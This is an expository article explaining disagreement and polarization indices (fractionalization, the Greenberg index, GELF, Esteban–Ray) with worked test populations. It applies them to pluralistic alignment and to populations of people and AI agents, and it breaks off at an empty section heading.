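# Polarization Indices and the Measurement of Value Disagreement Among Humans and AI Agents

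## What a disagreement index measures

A disagreement index is a rule that converts the positions of a population's members into one number measuring how divided they are. Economists and political scientists have used such indices the longest. Esteban and Ray (2010), in *Comparing Polarization Measures*, describe how researchers on civil conflict first looked at inequality of income and land, then at ethnic diversity. These measures missed deep social divisions, they write, so researchers turned to polarization, the degree to which a population splits into a few large and distant groups. More recently, AI researchers have applied similar calculations to populations that contain both people and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision.

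### Why alignment needs a measure of disagreement

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system uses its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The idea is simple when one user tells one assistant to book the cheapest flight that lands before noon, since the assistant either does so or doesn't. A common way to train for alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate higher more likely. When the raters disagree, this tends to fit the model to their average. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticizes current practice for this but grants that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve minority views.

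An average of people's values can suit none of them. Suppose half the users of an assistant think it should always ask before it spends their money, and the other half think that asking defeats the purpose of having it. An assistant that asks about half the time suits neither group. More facts may not resolve the disagreement, because people can also disagree about which facts matter and how. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) takes this point from the philosophical literature on pluralism. Saying that this assistant is or isn't "aligned with human values" leaves out how far apart its users are.

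*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes the approach of matching the spread of a model's answers to the spread of values among people, which requires a way to measure spread. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues against this whole approach on the grounds that pluralism depends on whether a system lets a disagreement stay visible in conversation or mirrors the user's view back. An index of positions doesn't measure that behavior, but it can be used to check how much disagreement there was to show.

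The problem grows when many AI agents act at once for different people. Each may serve its own user faithfully and still interfere with the others. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) object to treating humanity as a monolith and ask whom an agent is aligned with, and on what. They propose a misalignment score based on the chance that two randomly drawn agents hold incompatible goals. Testing agents one by one would miss such conflicts. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) compares agents that represent different cultures, and measures each agent's similarity to its human reference group separately from the agents' differences from one another. Agents that all drift towards culturally averaged answers can still score well on similarity to humans while hardly differing from one another.

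### What goes into an index

*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) defines an index as a function that takes an election and returns a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the election shows some feature. The same definition works for populations in general, except that some indices can exceed 1. Computing an index requires five choices: the population, what counts as one member of it, the groups or positions, the distances between those groups or positions, and the rule that combines everything into a number.

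A disagreement score means little without a named population. An agent's goals may be compatible with those of its developer's staff but conflict with those of the public.

Counting members is easy for people but hard for AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an imagined model that spawns seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, which could count as one agent or seventeen. The paper's principle is to count coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but observers have to infer these from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a more mechanical rule. It counts active AI systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model, and treats a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers tying individuals to hardware, which becomes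 difficult when one machine runs several models. Its alternative, counting basic computations, avoids the question of identity but is no use for a disagreement index, because a single computation holds no position.

A disagreement index can give different results depending on whether it counts instances or controllers. Suppose ninety people hold one view, ten AI agents hold the opposite view, and each agent then runs as nine instances. Counting instances now gives an even split of ninety against ninety, although nobody has changed their mind, while counting controllers still gives ninety against ten. Kierans and colleagues draw every agent with equal probability and advise against changing this, on grounds of fairness. This resembles one person, one vote when the agents are people, but if anyone can copy an agent, it gives the most weight to whoever runs the most copies, unless the counting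 rule prevents it.

Some indices require dividing the population into groups or positions, and others don't. A group's share, written *p* with a subscript for the group, is the fraction of the population in that group, so the ninety and the ten above have shares *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the word "polarization". Four of them, including how far apart the extremes are and how much of the opinion scale is empty, don't require groups. For the rest, a researcher must either identify groups from the peaks in the data or define them by something external, such as region or ethnicity. Measures that don't use groups still depend on the researcher's choices, such as the width of the bins used to calculate how much of the scale is empty.

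Distance, written *d*, is how far apart two positions or groups are. The crudest measure is 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". On a numerical scale, the obvious measure is the gap between two positions, though it may not match what people care about. In *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021) asked 60 researchers to rate how polarized opinion was in 15 charts, which showed opinions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then estimated how much each pairing of scale points contributed to the ratings. A pair of people at points 2 and 4, on opposite sides of neutral, added to the polarization score, while a pair at 1 and 3 added nothing, although the numerical gap is the same.

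The remaining choice is the aggregation rule. An index can average the distances between all pairs of members, measure each member's distance from some centre, or take only the gap between the two most extreme members. Bramson and colleagues call this last measure spread, and it is the same whether one member or half the population holds the most extreme position at one end.

### Axioms, and rankings that go wrong

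These choices leave an unlimited supply of formulas. An axiom is a condition that an index must satisfy, and its job is to rule formulas out. Usually it describes a change to the population and fixes which way the number must move. Two of the axioms that Esteban and Ray discuss show the pattern. Compress a single cluster of people towards its own centre, and polarization must not rise. Take three separate clusters in a row and tighten the two outer ones, each around its own centre, and polarization must not fall. (A measure of inequality would drop in both cases.)

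Axioms are useful partly because they let researchers debate specific assumptions about people instead of arguing vaguely about formulas. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) works out how each of a well-known set of axioms, published by Esteban and Ray in 1994, affects the formula. One requires the formula to take group size into account. Another requires each extra step of distance to add at least as much antagonism as the step before. A researcher who thinks hostility levels off between people who are already far apart can drop that axiom and keep the others.

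An index can satisfy the axioms and still rank distributions in ways that make little sense. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol start with three equal groups at the left, middle and right of a scale. They then move half of the middle group to points very close to the left group and the other half to points very close to the right group. Esteban and Ray argued that polarization must rise when a middle class disappears into the rich and the poor, but their 1994 index falls in this example at the setting that many empirical papers use. It falls because the formula treats people at slightly different points as separate groups, so the people who moved count as new small groups instead of enlarging the left and right groups. The index would have risen if they had moved exactly to the end points.

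Faliszewski and colleagues describe an election in which sixty voters each approve one of sixty candidates and disapprove of the rest, and no two voters approve the same candidate. An agreement index adapted from ranked voting gives this electorate 0.97 out of a possible 1, because 59 of the 60 voters disapprove of each candidate and the formula counts shared disapproval as agreement. They allow that this may be reasonable in a parliament, but it is hard to defend when residents are choosing which local projects to fund.

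The researchers know every position exactly, so a better survey would not correct either result. The rankings are wrong because the formula does not match what somebody wanted to know, and people want to know different things. Koudenburg and colleagues could code written explanations from 44 of their experts. Of these, 77 per cent mentioned clustering into groups, 43 per cent extreme positions, 39 per cent distance between the groups, and only 16 per cent an even balance of numbers. The standard deviation, a routine measure of spread, differed from the experts' average ratings by about 28 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because it scored mildly divided populations too high. The experts' ratings are not a neutral standard, though, because the researchers had first shown them an even split between the two extremes and labelled it 100.

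### Four test populations

Small invented populations make such differences easy to see. Each of the four below has 100 members, who can be people, AI agents or a mixture. Every member holds one position on a scale from 0 to 1. Here, 0 means that an AI agent must always ask before spending its user's money, and 1 means that it never has to ask.

| Test population | Where its 100 members stand |
|---|---|
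| Near-consensus | 90 at 0, 10 at 1 |
| Two extreme camps | 50 at 0, 50 at 1 |
| Two moderate camps | 50 at 0.4, 50 at 0.6 |
| Ten-way spread | 10 at each of ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 |

A reader ranking them from least to most divided would probably put the case with two extreme camps at the top. The other three are harder to place, and even the top rank depends on what the ranking is for.

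A disagreement index can measure how often two members would clash, which matters where agents meet in pairs, as when one person's purchasing agent bargains with another's. If any difference of position counts as a clash, Ten-way spread is the most divided of the four populations, because each member agrees with only nine others, compared with forty-nine in either two-camp population. Two extreme camps and Two moderate camps tie for second, and Near-consensus comes last. If a clash requires a gap of at least half the scale, nobody in Two moderate camps clashes, so that population falls to the bottom and Two extreme camps moves to the top.

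Someone worried about civil conflict, or about coalitions of agents working against each other, would ask how close a population is to two hostile blocs. *Group Based Approach to Measuring Polarization* looks for distance from opponents and concentration within groups. Two extreme camps has both in full. Ten-way spread was the most divided case when any difference counted as a clash, but it has no significant blocs and arguably ranks last here. The middle of the ranking is debatable because Two moderate camps has equal, united blocs that stand close together, while Near-consensus has blocs as far apart as the scale allows, but one of them has only ten members. Positions alone cannot show whether any of these blocs are hostile.

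*How far is everyone from agreement?* An index can measure how far people would have to move to reach a common policy. Two extreme camps is again the worst case, because all hundred members would have to move half the length of the scale to meet at the midpoint. Ten-way spread comes next, since eighty of its members stand farther from the midpoint than anyone in Two moderate camps does. Near-consensus can reach agreement if ten members cross the entire scale and the other ninety stay put. In Two moderate camps, all hundred have to move, but only by a tenth of the scale each. A mediator may well prefer a hundred small concessions to ten complete ones. Someone who wants most people to be content with the policy already would choose Near-consensus.

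Research on elections has the same problem with single-number measures. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) examines a much-studied agreement index for voters who rank candidates. The index is 0 when half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. It is also 0 when every possible ranking is equally common, so it cannot distinguish two opposed blocs from a population with no blocs.

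## Fractionalization, the chance that two people belong to different groups

Fractionalization is the probability that two randomly drawn members of a population belong to different groups. Most economists who wanted a number for ethnic diversity have used it, and Kierans and colleagues build their misalignment score for people and AI agents on the same probability. The formula needs only the group shares. With *k* groups,

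*F* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

To see why this gives a probability, draw one member at random, put them back and draw again. Both draws come from group 1 with probability *p*₁ × *p*₁, both come from group 2 with probability *p*₂ × *p*₂, and so on. The squares therefore add up to the chance that the two draws match, and one minus that sum is the chance that they differ. (Without putting the first member back, the chance is slightly higher, 0.505 instead of 0.50 for a hundred people split evenly. The standard formula ignores this.)

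In the test populations, each occupied position can count as a group. Near-consensus has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.82, so it scores 0.18. Two extreme camps and Two moderate camps both score 0.50, because the formula does not include the distance between positions. Ten-way spread scores 0.90.

Ten-way spread scores highest because it has the most groups. When *k* groups are equally large, each share is 1/*k*, the squares add up to 1/*k*, and *F* is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.50 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.90 for ten. Splitting a group always raises *F*. If a group with share *p* divides into factions with shares *a* and *b*, then *p*² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*, so the sum of squares falls by 2*ab* and *F* rises by the same amount. Suppose the fifty members of Two extreme camps who want agents always to ask for permission split into two equal factions over how the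 agent should word the question. *F* rises from 0.50 to 0.625, although the disagreement about asking for permission has not changed.

### The data behind the index

Statisticians call the formula the Gini–Simpson index, after work by Gini in 1912 and Simpson in 1949. The linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed the same index in 1956 (Bossert, D'Ambrosio and La Ferrara, 2011, *A Generalized Index of Fractionalization*). He wanted to know how easily the people of an area could communicate, and the chance that two of them speak different languages approximately measures that.

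The index entered economics through data from the *Atlas Narodov Mira*, an atlas of the world's peoples that Soviet ethnographers published in 1964. Taylor and Hudson published scores based on it in 1972, known as ELF (ethnolinguistic fractionalization). *Africa's Growth Tragedy* (Easterly and Levine, 1997) then used ELF to help explain why some countries had grown much more slowly than others. In its data, going from a homogeneous country to a highly diverse one was associated with a drop of more than two percentage points in annual growth. The paper also linked Africa's high diversity to low schooling, political instability, government deficits and poor infrastructure. Fractionalization soon became a standard variable in statistical models of growth.

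The atlas sorts people mainly by language, so it makes much of Latin America look homogeneous. *Fractionalization* (Alesina, Devleeschauwer and colleagues, 2002) replaced the single score with separate scores for ethnicity, language and religion, covering about 190 countries. A country's scores can differ widely. In the paper's data, about 88 per cent of Bolivians have Spanish as their mother tongue, which gives a linguistic fractionalization of about 0.22. The ethnic data divide Bolivians into Aymara, Quechua, mestizos, whites and others, with no group above 31 per cent, which gives an ethnic fractionalization of about 0.74.

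With the new ethnic scores, an increase from 0 to 1 was associated with 1.9 percentage points less growth a year. The association disappeared once Alesina and colleagues controlled for schooling, telephones and similar variables, which they interpret as the channels through which diversity slows growth. Ethnic fractionalization is also higher in poor countries near the equator, which they acknowledge makes it hard to separate the effects of diversity and geography. Religious fractionalization, by contrast, was associated with better government. They think this is because people can declare a minority religion in tolerant countries but hide it under repressive regimes. If that is right, the kind of government partly determines the reported religious shares that were supposed to explain it.

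### Which groups to count

An index can also mislead if it counts the wrong groups, even when their shares are accurate. Posner (2004), in *Measuring Ethnic Fractionalization in Africa*, gives Kenya as an example. Easterly and Levine attribute Kenya's growth-damaging policies to rivalry among three coalitions, the Kikuyu, the Luo and the Kalenjin. But the ELF score in their statistical analysis, 0.83, comes from the atlas's list of 21 groups, and the three coalitions alone would give 0.57. In Posner's account, the other groups may matter in other ways, but they don't compete over economic policy as separate groups, and that competition is how diversity is supposed to slow growth.

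Posner therefore built an index of politically relevant ethnic groups, called PREG, for 42 African countries. He and his assistants read between five and twenty sources on each country's politics, dropped the groups the sources never mentioned, merged those that acted together, and put the remaining shares into the usual formula. Tanzania's score fell from 0.93 to 0.59, while Rwanda's rose from 0.14 to 0.26 because the atlas had put Hutu and Tutsi into a single category. When Posner reran the growth analysis on African countries alone, the estimated effect of ELF was too small to distinguish from zero, while that of PREG was about twice as large and statistically significant.

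Choosing groups by their role in politics invites circular reasoning. Fearon (2003), in *Ethnic Structure and Cultural Diversity around the World*, gives the examples of Somalia and Botswana. Soviet ethnographers in the 1960s saw Somalia as highly homogeneous, plausibly, since Somalis share a language and a religion. After the civil war of the 1990s, a researcher would be tempted to count the clans instead and conclude that Somalia had been diverse all along. Botswana's Tswana majority likewise consists of eight subtribes, but the country prospered, and researchers can plausibly code it as homogeneous. Fearon argues that if it had collapsed, they would have taken this as confirmation that diversity leads to poor growth and conflict. Posner defends his choice of groups by saying that he looked at who takes part in policymaking and ignored how the economy turned out. His scores for Somalia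 and Botswana, both 0, support him.

A list of relevant groups is valid for only one purpose and one period. The Kalenjin became a major force in Kenyan national politics only after 1978, when Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, became president. A list made for economic policy may be wrong for elections. *Measuring the Ethno-Linguistic Fractionalization (ELF) Index at the Micro-Level* (2026) reports that shared ethnicity strongly predicted shared voting intentions in five survey waves between 2005 and 2018. A group that Posner leaves out could therefore still belong in an index meant to explain votes.

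Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide people. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2011), in *The Political Economy of Linguistic Cleavages*, calculate fractionalization at fifteen levels of a family tree of 6,912 languages, from whole language families down to individual languages. When every language counts as a group, Chad scores 0.95 and Zambia 0.85. When only families count, Chad is still the seventh most diverse of 225 countries and territories, but Zambia drops to 176th, because 99.5 per cent of Zambians speak a language of the Niger-Congo family. Across all 225, the correlation between scores at the coarsest and finest levels is only 0.53.

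The level of division that matters depends on the outcome. Coarse divisions better predicted how little a country redistributes income, while fine ones better predicted slow growth. Desmet and colleagues suggest that groups with old, deep divisions have more sharply opposed interests, while even a minor language barrier can hinder trade. They present the results as correlations and do not claim causes.

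The test populations' scores are just as sensitive to grouping. If the researcher splits the scale at its midpoint, Ten-way spread becomes two groups of fifty and scores 0.50, the same as Two extreme camps. If everyone between 0.3 and 0.7 counts as a moderate, Two moderate camps becomes one group and scores 0.

### Adding distance

Sri Lanka and Switzerland have nearly identical ELF scores, as Posner points out. In Sri Lanka, a civil war between Sinhalese and Tamils had killed more than 60,000 people by the time he wrote, whereas divisions between Switzerland's language groups have never led to violence. Fractionalization cannot register how deep a division is. Greenberg's 1956 paper already contained a second index that can take this into account, provided that someone supplies the distances. The Greenberg index is the average distance between two randomly drawn members:

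*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

The sum counts each pair of groups twice, once in each order, so for two groups it equals 2*p*₁*p*₂*d*₁₂. If the distance between every two different groups is 1, the index equals fractionalization.

| Test population | Fractionalization | Greenberg index |
|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Two extreme camps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two moderate camps | 0.50 | 0.10 |
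| Ten-way spread | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The "two moderate camps" case drops to last place because its camps are only 0.2 apart, which gives it a value of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The "ten-way spread" case is no longer first because many of its members are close to one another.

Including distances also makes the index less sensitive to how a researcher divides people into groups. If a group splits into factions with population shares *a* and *b*, a small distance *d* apart, and their distances to other groups stay the same, the index rises by only 2*abd* instead of 2*ab*. A researcher can therefore list Venetian and Italian as separate languages without treating them as being as different as Greek and Turkish.

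Fearon used the Greenberg index to measure what he calls cultural fractionalization. He treated two groups as more similar the more branches their languages share on the family tree. Belarus and Cyprus have almost the same ordinary fractionalization, 0.37 and 0.36. On the cultural index, Belarus falls to 0.22 because Belarusians, Russians, Ukrainians and Poles all speak Slavic languages. Cyprus stays at 0.36 because Greek and Turkish come from unrelated families. But language is an imperfect guide to hostility. Hutu and Tutsi in Burundi speak the same language, so the linguistic distance between them is 0.

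For redistribution, distances between groups seem to matter. *Linguistic Diversity and Redistribution* (Desmet, Weber and Ortuño-Ortín, 2009) compared government spending on transfers and subsidies in up to 105 countries. The Greenberg index had a statistically significant effect in all eight main models, while plain fractionalization was not significant in six of them, even by a lenient test. A rise of one standard deviation in the Greenberg index was associated with a fall in redistribution of about one percentage point of GDP, from an average of 9.5 per cent. But models using either index explain nearly the same share of the variation between countries, so the Greenberg index's advantage is smaller than the significance tests suggest.

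The result also depends on how the researchers turn a language tree into distances. Their formula has an exponent that sets how quickly distance shrinks as two languages share more branches. Greek and Italian are 0.74 apart with Fearon's exponent of 0.5, but 0.13 apart with the 0.05 that Desmet and colleagues prefer. Chinese and Italian are 1 apart with either exponent. Desmet and colleagues chose 0.05 from a range of values that predicted redistribution well. They report that values outside that range still did better than ignoring distance, but anyone using the index for another purpose has no independent reason to choose 0.05.

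Adding distances changes which population scores highest. For a fixed number of groups, fractionalization peaks when they are all the same size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Greenberg index peaks at 0.50, when half the population stands at each end. Three equal groups at 0, 0.5 and 1 score 0.44, so moving the middle group out to the two ends raises the score. The index resembles a measure of polarization in this respect, but it averages over pairs, so a few large distances can offset many small ones. Two equal camps 0.36 apart would score 0.18, the same as Near-consensus.

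### An index without groups

Bossert and colleagues start from individuals, so their index doesn't require the researcher to draw groups beforehand. For every two people *i* and *j*, the researcher supplies a similarity *s*ᵢⱼ, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. In a population of *n* people, the generalized index, which they call GELF, is

GELF = 1 − (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The generalized ethnolinguistic fractionalization index (GELF) is the average dissimilarity between two randomly drawn people. In a population of three people, two of whom are identical, GELF is 4/9 if the third is completely different from both. This equals the fractionalization of two groups with shares of 2/3 and 1/3. If the third person instead has a similarity of 1/2 to each of the others, GELF falls to 2/9. When the population consists of groups of identical people, GELF is the Greenberg index with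 distance equal to one minus similarity.

Bossert and colleagues prove that four axioms allow only this formula, up to multiplication by a positive constant. Normalization requires a score of 0 when everyone is identical and a positive score when everyone is completely different. Anonymity requires the score to stay the same if people swap places. Replication invariance requires that, when everyone is completely different, replacing each person with the same number of identical copies leaves the score unchanged. Two opposed individuals therefore score the same as two opposed camps of fifty people each.

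The remaining axiom, additivity, concerns two sets of similarities for the same number of people. Add them together pair by pair, leaving each person's similarity to themselves at 1. The score of the result must equal the sum of the two original scores, minus the score of a population in which nobody resembles anybody else. (The subtraction keeps the formula from counting each person's similarity to themselves twice.)

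Additivity is the axiom most open to dispute. Together with anonymity, it gives every pair the same weight, regardless of the rest of the population. A disagreement between two people counts the same whether each has forty-nine allies or none. Anyone who thinks people become more hostile when they belong to a large group has a reason to reject both the axiom and the formula.

GELF can rank places very differently from ELF because similarity can cover any characteristic. In data from the 1990 US census, Hawaii was the most diverse state by ethnicity alone and California the fifth. When Bossert and colleagues added similarity in income, education and employment, Hawaii dropped to 42nd and California to 30th, because economic opportunities there were more equal across ethnic groups than in other states. The new ranking measures ethnic and economic differences together, so it doesn't contradict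 the old ranking of ethnic variety. It also depends on how the researcher combines those differences.

### What the score is good for

Even when the groups are chosen correctly, very different populations can have the same fractionalization. Posner compares a country with two equal groups to one whose three groups make up two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth of the population. Both score 0.50. He expects intense rivalry in the evenly split country, where mobilizing a few more supporters could bring large gains, and a more moderate contest in the country with a dominant group. Fearon describes a country where one group has 48 per cent of the population and the rest belong to groups of 1 per cent each. It scores 0.76, while a country with four equal groups scores 0.75.

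These weaknesses matter less when an outcome depends on chance meetings between two people, such as whether two strangers can talk to each other, which is close to what Greenberg wanted to measure. Fearon also defends fractionalization as an overall index of diversity because it is easy to interpret and, unlike a simple count of groups, accounts for their sizes. Those who prefer a count can use the effective number of groups, 1/(1 − *F*), which is the number of equally large groups that would give the same score. It is 10 for Ten-way spread, 2 for either of the two-camp populations and about 1.2 for Near-consensus.

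Alesina and colleagues also tried polarization indices in their models and found that fractionalization explained growth and the quality of government somewhat better. Fractionalization has a weaker record in predicting civil war. This makes sense if wars tend to be fought between a few large groups, because splitting a large group into smaller ones raises fractionalization.

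## The Esteban–Ray index

In their 1994 paper, *On the Measurement of Polarization*, Esteban and Ray imagine a society with ten equally large groups at incomes 1 to 10. Everyone at incomes 1 to 5 moves to 3, and everyone at 6 to 10 moves to 8, which leaves two groups of identical people far apart. Most readers would call this society more divided than the old one, yet every standard measure of inequality falls.

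These measures have to fall because they decrease whenever a richer person gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. The move to 3 and 8 amounts to a series of such transfers within each half of society. The Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two randomly drawn incomes divided by twice the mean income, drops from 0.30 to 0.23. The Greenberg index is the same average gap without the division, so it drops from 3.3 to 2.5. Fractionalization drops from 0.90 to 0.50 because there are fewer groups.

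Inequality and polarization often rise together, for instance when two income groups move farther apart. But when incomes become more equal within each of two separate ranges, inequality falls while polarization rises. In *Polarization*, Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004) argue for a separate measure because they want to study organized unrest, such as strikes, demonstrations and revolts. Such unrest depends on people both feeling estranged from others and identifying with a group, and inequality covers only the estrangement.

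### Identification and alienation

The model starts with one person's feelings about another. Alienation is the estrangement this person feels, and it grows with the distance between the two. Identification is the solidarity the person feels with their own group, and it grows with the number of people who hold exactly the same position. Together they determine the person's effective antagonism, written *T*, which is zero towards anyone at the same position. Polarization is the sum of effective antagonism over all pairs:

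*P* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *T*(*p*ᵢ, *d*ᵢⱼ)

The sum includes each pair in both directions because a member of a large group feels more antagonism towards a member of a small group than the other way round.

Both assumptions can be challenged. Poor people may resent the rich without the rich resenting them back. Duclos and colleagues sketch a one-sided version of the measure for such cases. Under this version, the most polarized society has two clusters, and the poorer one is larger.

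Identification raises a harder problem, because the formula assumes that each member's antagonism grows with the size of the group. An old argument about collective action, from Pareto and Olson, holds that small groups are sometimes better than large ones at getting what they want, because members of a large group are tempted to leave the work to others. Duclos and colleagues reply with a model by Esteban and Ray in which, under certain conditions, larger groups are more effective in total even though each member may do less. But the formula's assumption about each member's antagonism is stronger than the assumption that the group's total effort grows.

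### Condition H and the three axioms

So far *T* could be almost any function. Esteban and Ray narrow it down with a basic requirement, Condition H, and three axioms. Condition H concerns population size. If one society is at least as polarized as another, this must remain true when both populations grow by the same factor. (Esteban and Ray count people instead of using shares. With counts, doubling every group makes the final index eight times as large at the commonly used setting, so raw scores for countries of different sizes aren't comparable. Shares avoid the problem.)

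Each axiom takes a population of three groups and changes it to look more like two opposed blocs. Polarization must then rise.

- **Axiom 1, merging.** A large group faces two small groups of equal size that stand close together. The small groups merge at the point halfway between them.
- **Axiom 2, drifting.** Two groups of unequal size stand at the ends, and another group stands between them, nearer to the smaller one. It moves nearer still.
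- **Axiom 3, the vanishing middle.** Two equal groups stand at the ends, and another stands exactly halfway. People leave the middle for the two ends in equal numbers.

The table gives an example of each with 100 people on a scale from 0 to 1. Its last column uses Esteban and Ray's formula at the common setting α = 1.

| Change | Before | After | Greenberg index | Esteban–Ray index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
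| Merging | 60 at 0, 20 at 0.8, 20 at 1 | 60 at 0, 40 at 0.9 | 0.448 → 0.432 | 0.176 → 0.216 |
| Drifting | 50 at 0, 20 at 0.6, 30 at 1 | 50 at 0, 20 at 0.8, 30 at 1 | 0.468 → 0.484 | 0.174 → 0.182 |
| Vanishing middle | 30 at 0, 40 at 0.5, 30 at 1 | 40 at 0, 20 at 0.5, 40 at 1 | 0.420 → 0.480 | 0.138 → 0.176 |

The Greenberg index rises in two of the three cases. It falls only when the small groups merge, because their members used to disagree slightly and now agree. The merging axiom is therefore the one that distinguishes polarization from average distance.

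### The theorem

Esteban and Ray's theorem is that an index built from effective antagonism satisfies Condition H and the three axioms only if it has the form

*P* = *K* Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ¹⁺ᵅ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

where α is above 0 and at most about 1.6. The constant *K* is any positive number and only sets the scale. The exponent α sets how strongly identification matters. At α = 0, group size has no effect on how anyone feels, and the formula is the Greenberg index. At α = 1, doubling a group's share doubles the antagonism that each of its members feels.

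Identification takes the form of a power, *p*ᵢᵅ, because of Condition H. If rankings must stay the same under any change of scale, then doubling a group has to multiply its members' antagonism by the same factor whether the group started with ten people or ten thousand, and a power has this property.

Antagonism is proportional to distance because the merging and drifting axioms together require each extra step of distance to add the same amount of antagonism. When a middle group drifts, it moves the same distance away from the large group as toward the small one. The antagonism gained has to outweigh the antagonism lost even when the end groups are almost the same size, so an extra step must add at least as much antagonism between people who are already far apart as between people who are close. Merging sets the opposite limit. If the two small groups that merge are tiny, nearly all the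 antagonism in the population is between them and the large group. For the merger to raise polarization, antagonism at the midpoint can't be lower than the average of antagonism at the two original points, so an extra step can't add more antagonism at large distances than at small ones.

The upper limit on α comes from the vanishing-middle condition, which requires polarization to rise when people move from the middle to the two ends in equal numbers. Suppose 15 people stand at each end and 70 in the middle, and then 10 move from the middle to each end, making the groups 25, 50 and 25. At α = 1 the score rises from 0.096 to 0.125. At α = 2 it falls from 0.055 to 0.047, because shrinking the large middle group removes more antagonism than the larger end groups add. The limit, calculated numerically, is about 1.6.

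The theorem allows values of α so low that the index can fall when inequality falls. In Esteban and Ray's example, moving from ten groups to two lowers inequality. The index rises from 0.33 to 1.25 at α = 1, but it falls if α is below about 0.17. *Polarization in Networks* (Huremović and Ozkes, 2021) notes that Esteban and Ray proposed an additional axiom that raises the minimum α to 1.

### Scores for the test populations

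With α = 1 and *K* = 1, the four test populations score as follows.

| Test population | Greenberg index | Esteban–Ray index |
|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Two extreme camps | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two moderate camps | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ten-way spread | 0.37 | 0.037 |

Ten-way spread falls from second place to last because each of its members identifies with only a tenth of the population. The other three scores are half their Greenberg values, as is always the case with two groups at α = 1. The sum is *p*₁²*p*₂*d* + *p*₂²*p*₁*d*, which simplifies to *p*₁*p*₂*d* because the shares add up to 1. Identification therefore doesn't change how two-group populations rank against one another at this α.

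Near-consensus scores higher than Two moderate camps for the same reason as on the Greenberg index. Its groups are very unequal in size, but they are five times as far apart. Its score is higher at every value of α that the theorem allows.

Whether this ranking is reasonable depends on which group feels the antagonism. In Near-consensus, the ninety contribute 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 and the ten contribute only 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009. Under the formula, a large, united bloc is strongly antagonistic towards a small minority. That is plausible where a majority persecutes a minority, but much less so where the majority hardly thinks about the minority. If only the ten felt antagonism, Near-consensus would score 0.009, which is less than the 0.025 that each moderate camp contributes.

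### Positions without ready-made groups

The formula counts people as a group only if they hold exactly the same position, so a small change in position can make the score jump. The population with 30, 40 and 30 members in the axiom table scores 0.138. If the 40 in the middle split evenly and move to the two ends, the score rises to 0.25, but if they stop 0.05 short, it falls to 0.128. Duclos and colleagues call the discontinuity "unpleasant". In practice, hardly any two people have exactly the same income, so a researcher has to sort people into brackets first, and the score then depends on the brackets.

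Their 2004 version replaces group size with density, written *f*(*x*), which is how concentrated the population is around position *x*. The sum becomes an integral:

*P* = ∫∫ *f*(*x*)¹⁺ᵅ *f*(*y*) |*x* − *y*| d*y* d*x*

The formula has the same form, but the axioms are new. Two of them are the rules about compressing clusters given earlier as examples. The third requires polarization to rise when the two inner clusters in a symmetric row of four move outwards. The last is a version of Condition H. Together they restrict α to between 0.25 and 1.

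The upper limit on α comes from the rule that shrinking a single cluster must not raise the score. When the cluster shrinks to half its width, all distances halve and the density doubles. Alienation falls by half and identification rises by a factor of 2ᵅ, so the score changes by a factor of 2ᵅ⁻¹ and would rise if α were above 1. The lower limit comes from tightening the two outer clusters. People within each cluster become less alienated from one another, and identification grows enough to make up for this only if α is at least 0.25.

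At exactly α = 1, compressing the whole population leaves the score unchanged. A society in which everyone moves halfway towards the average counts as no less polarized than before. Duclos and colleagues don't think a satisfactory measure has to behave like this, which is why they prefer to keep a range of values. (In the 1994 formula, halving all distances halves the score at any α, provided that no groups merge.)

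The density version has no jump between brackets, but the researcher must estimate the density. The usual method turns each person in the sample into a small bump and adds the bumps up. The width of the bumps determines whether neighbours blend into one group or stay apart. The four test populations have no score until the researcher chooses a width, because a hundred people at a few exact points have infinite density there. Duclos and colleagues choose the width with a formula that keeps the expected error small for a given sample size.

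They applied the index to household incomes in 21 countries around 1990. At α = 0.25, the ranking was almost the same as the Gini ranking. At α = 1, the correlation between the two was 0.68. The Czech Republic had the lowest inequality but ranked eleventh in polarization. The United States had the third-highest inequality but only the thirteenth-highest polarization.

Britain and the United States had nearly identical Gini coefficients (0.338 and 0.339), but Britain scored higher on the polarization index (0.172 against 0.155). British incomes bunched at around 40 per cent of the mean, whereas the American distribution was very flat between 25 and 125 per cent. Average alienation was therefore about the same in both countries, but average identification was higher in Britain (0.61 against 0.54). Neither country had two distinct income groups. A higher score can come from a single sharp peak,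 so it is not evidence that a society has split in two.

### What the 1994 theorem took for granted

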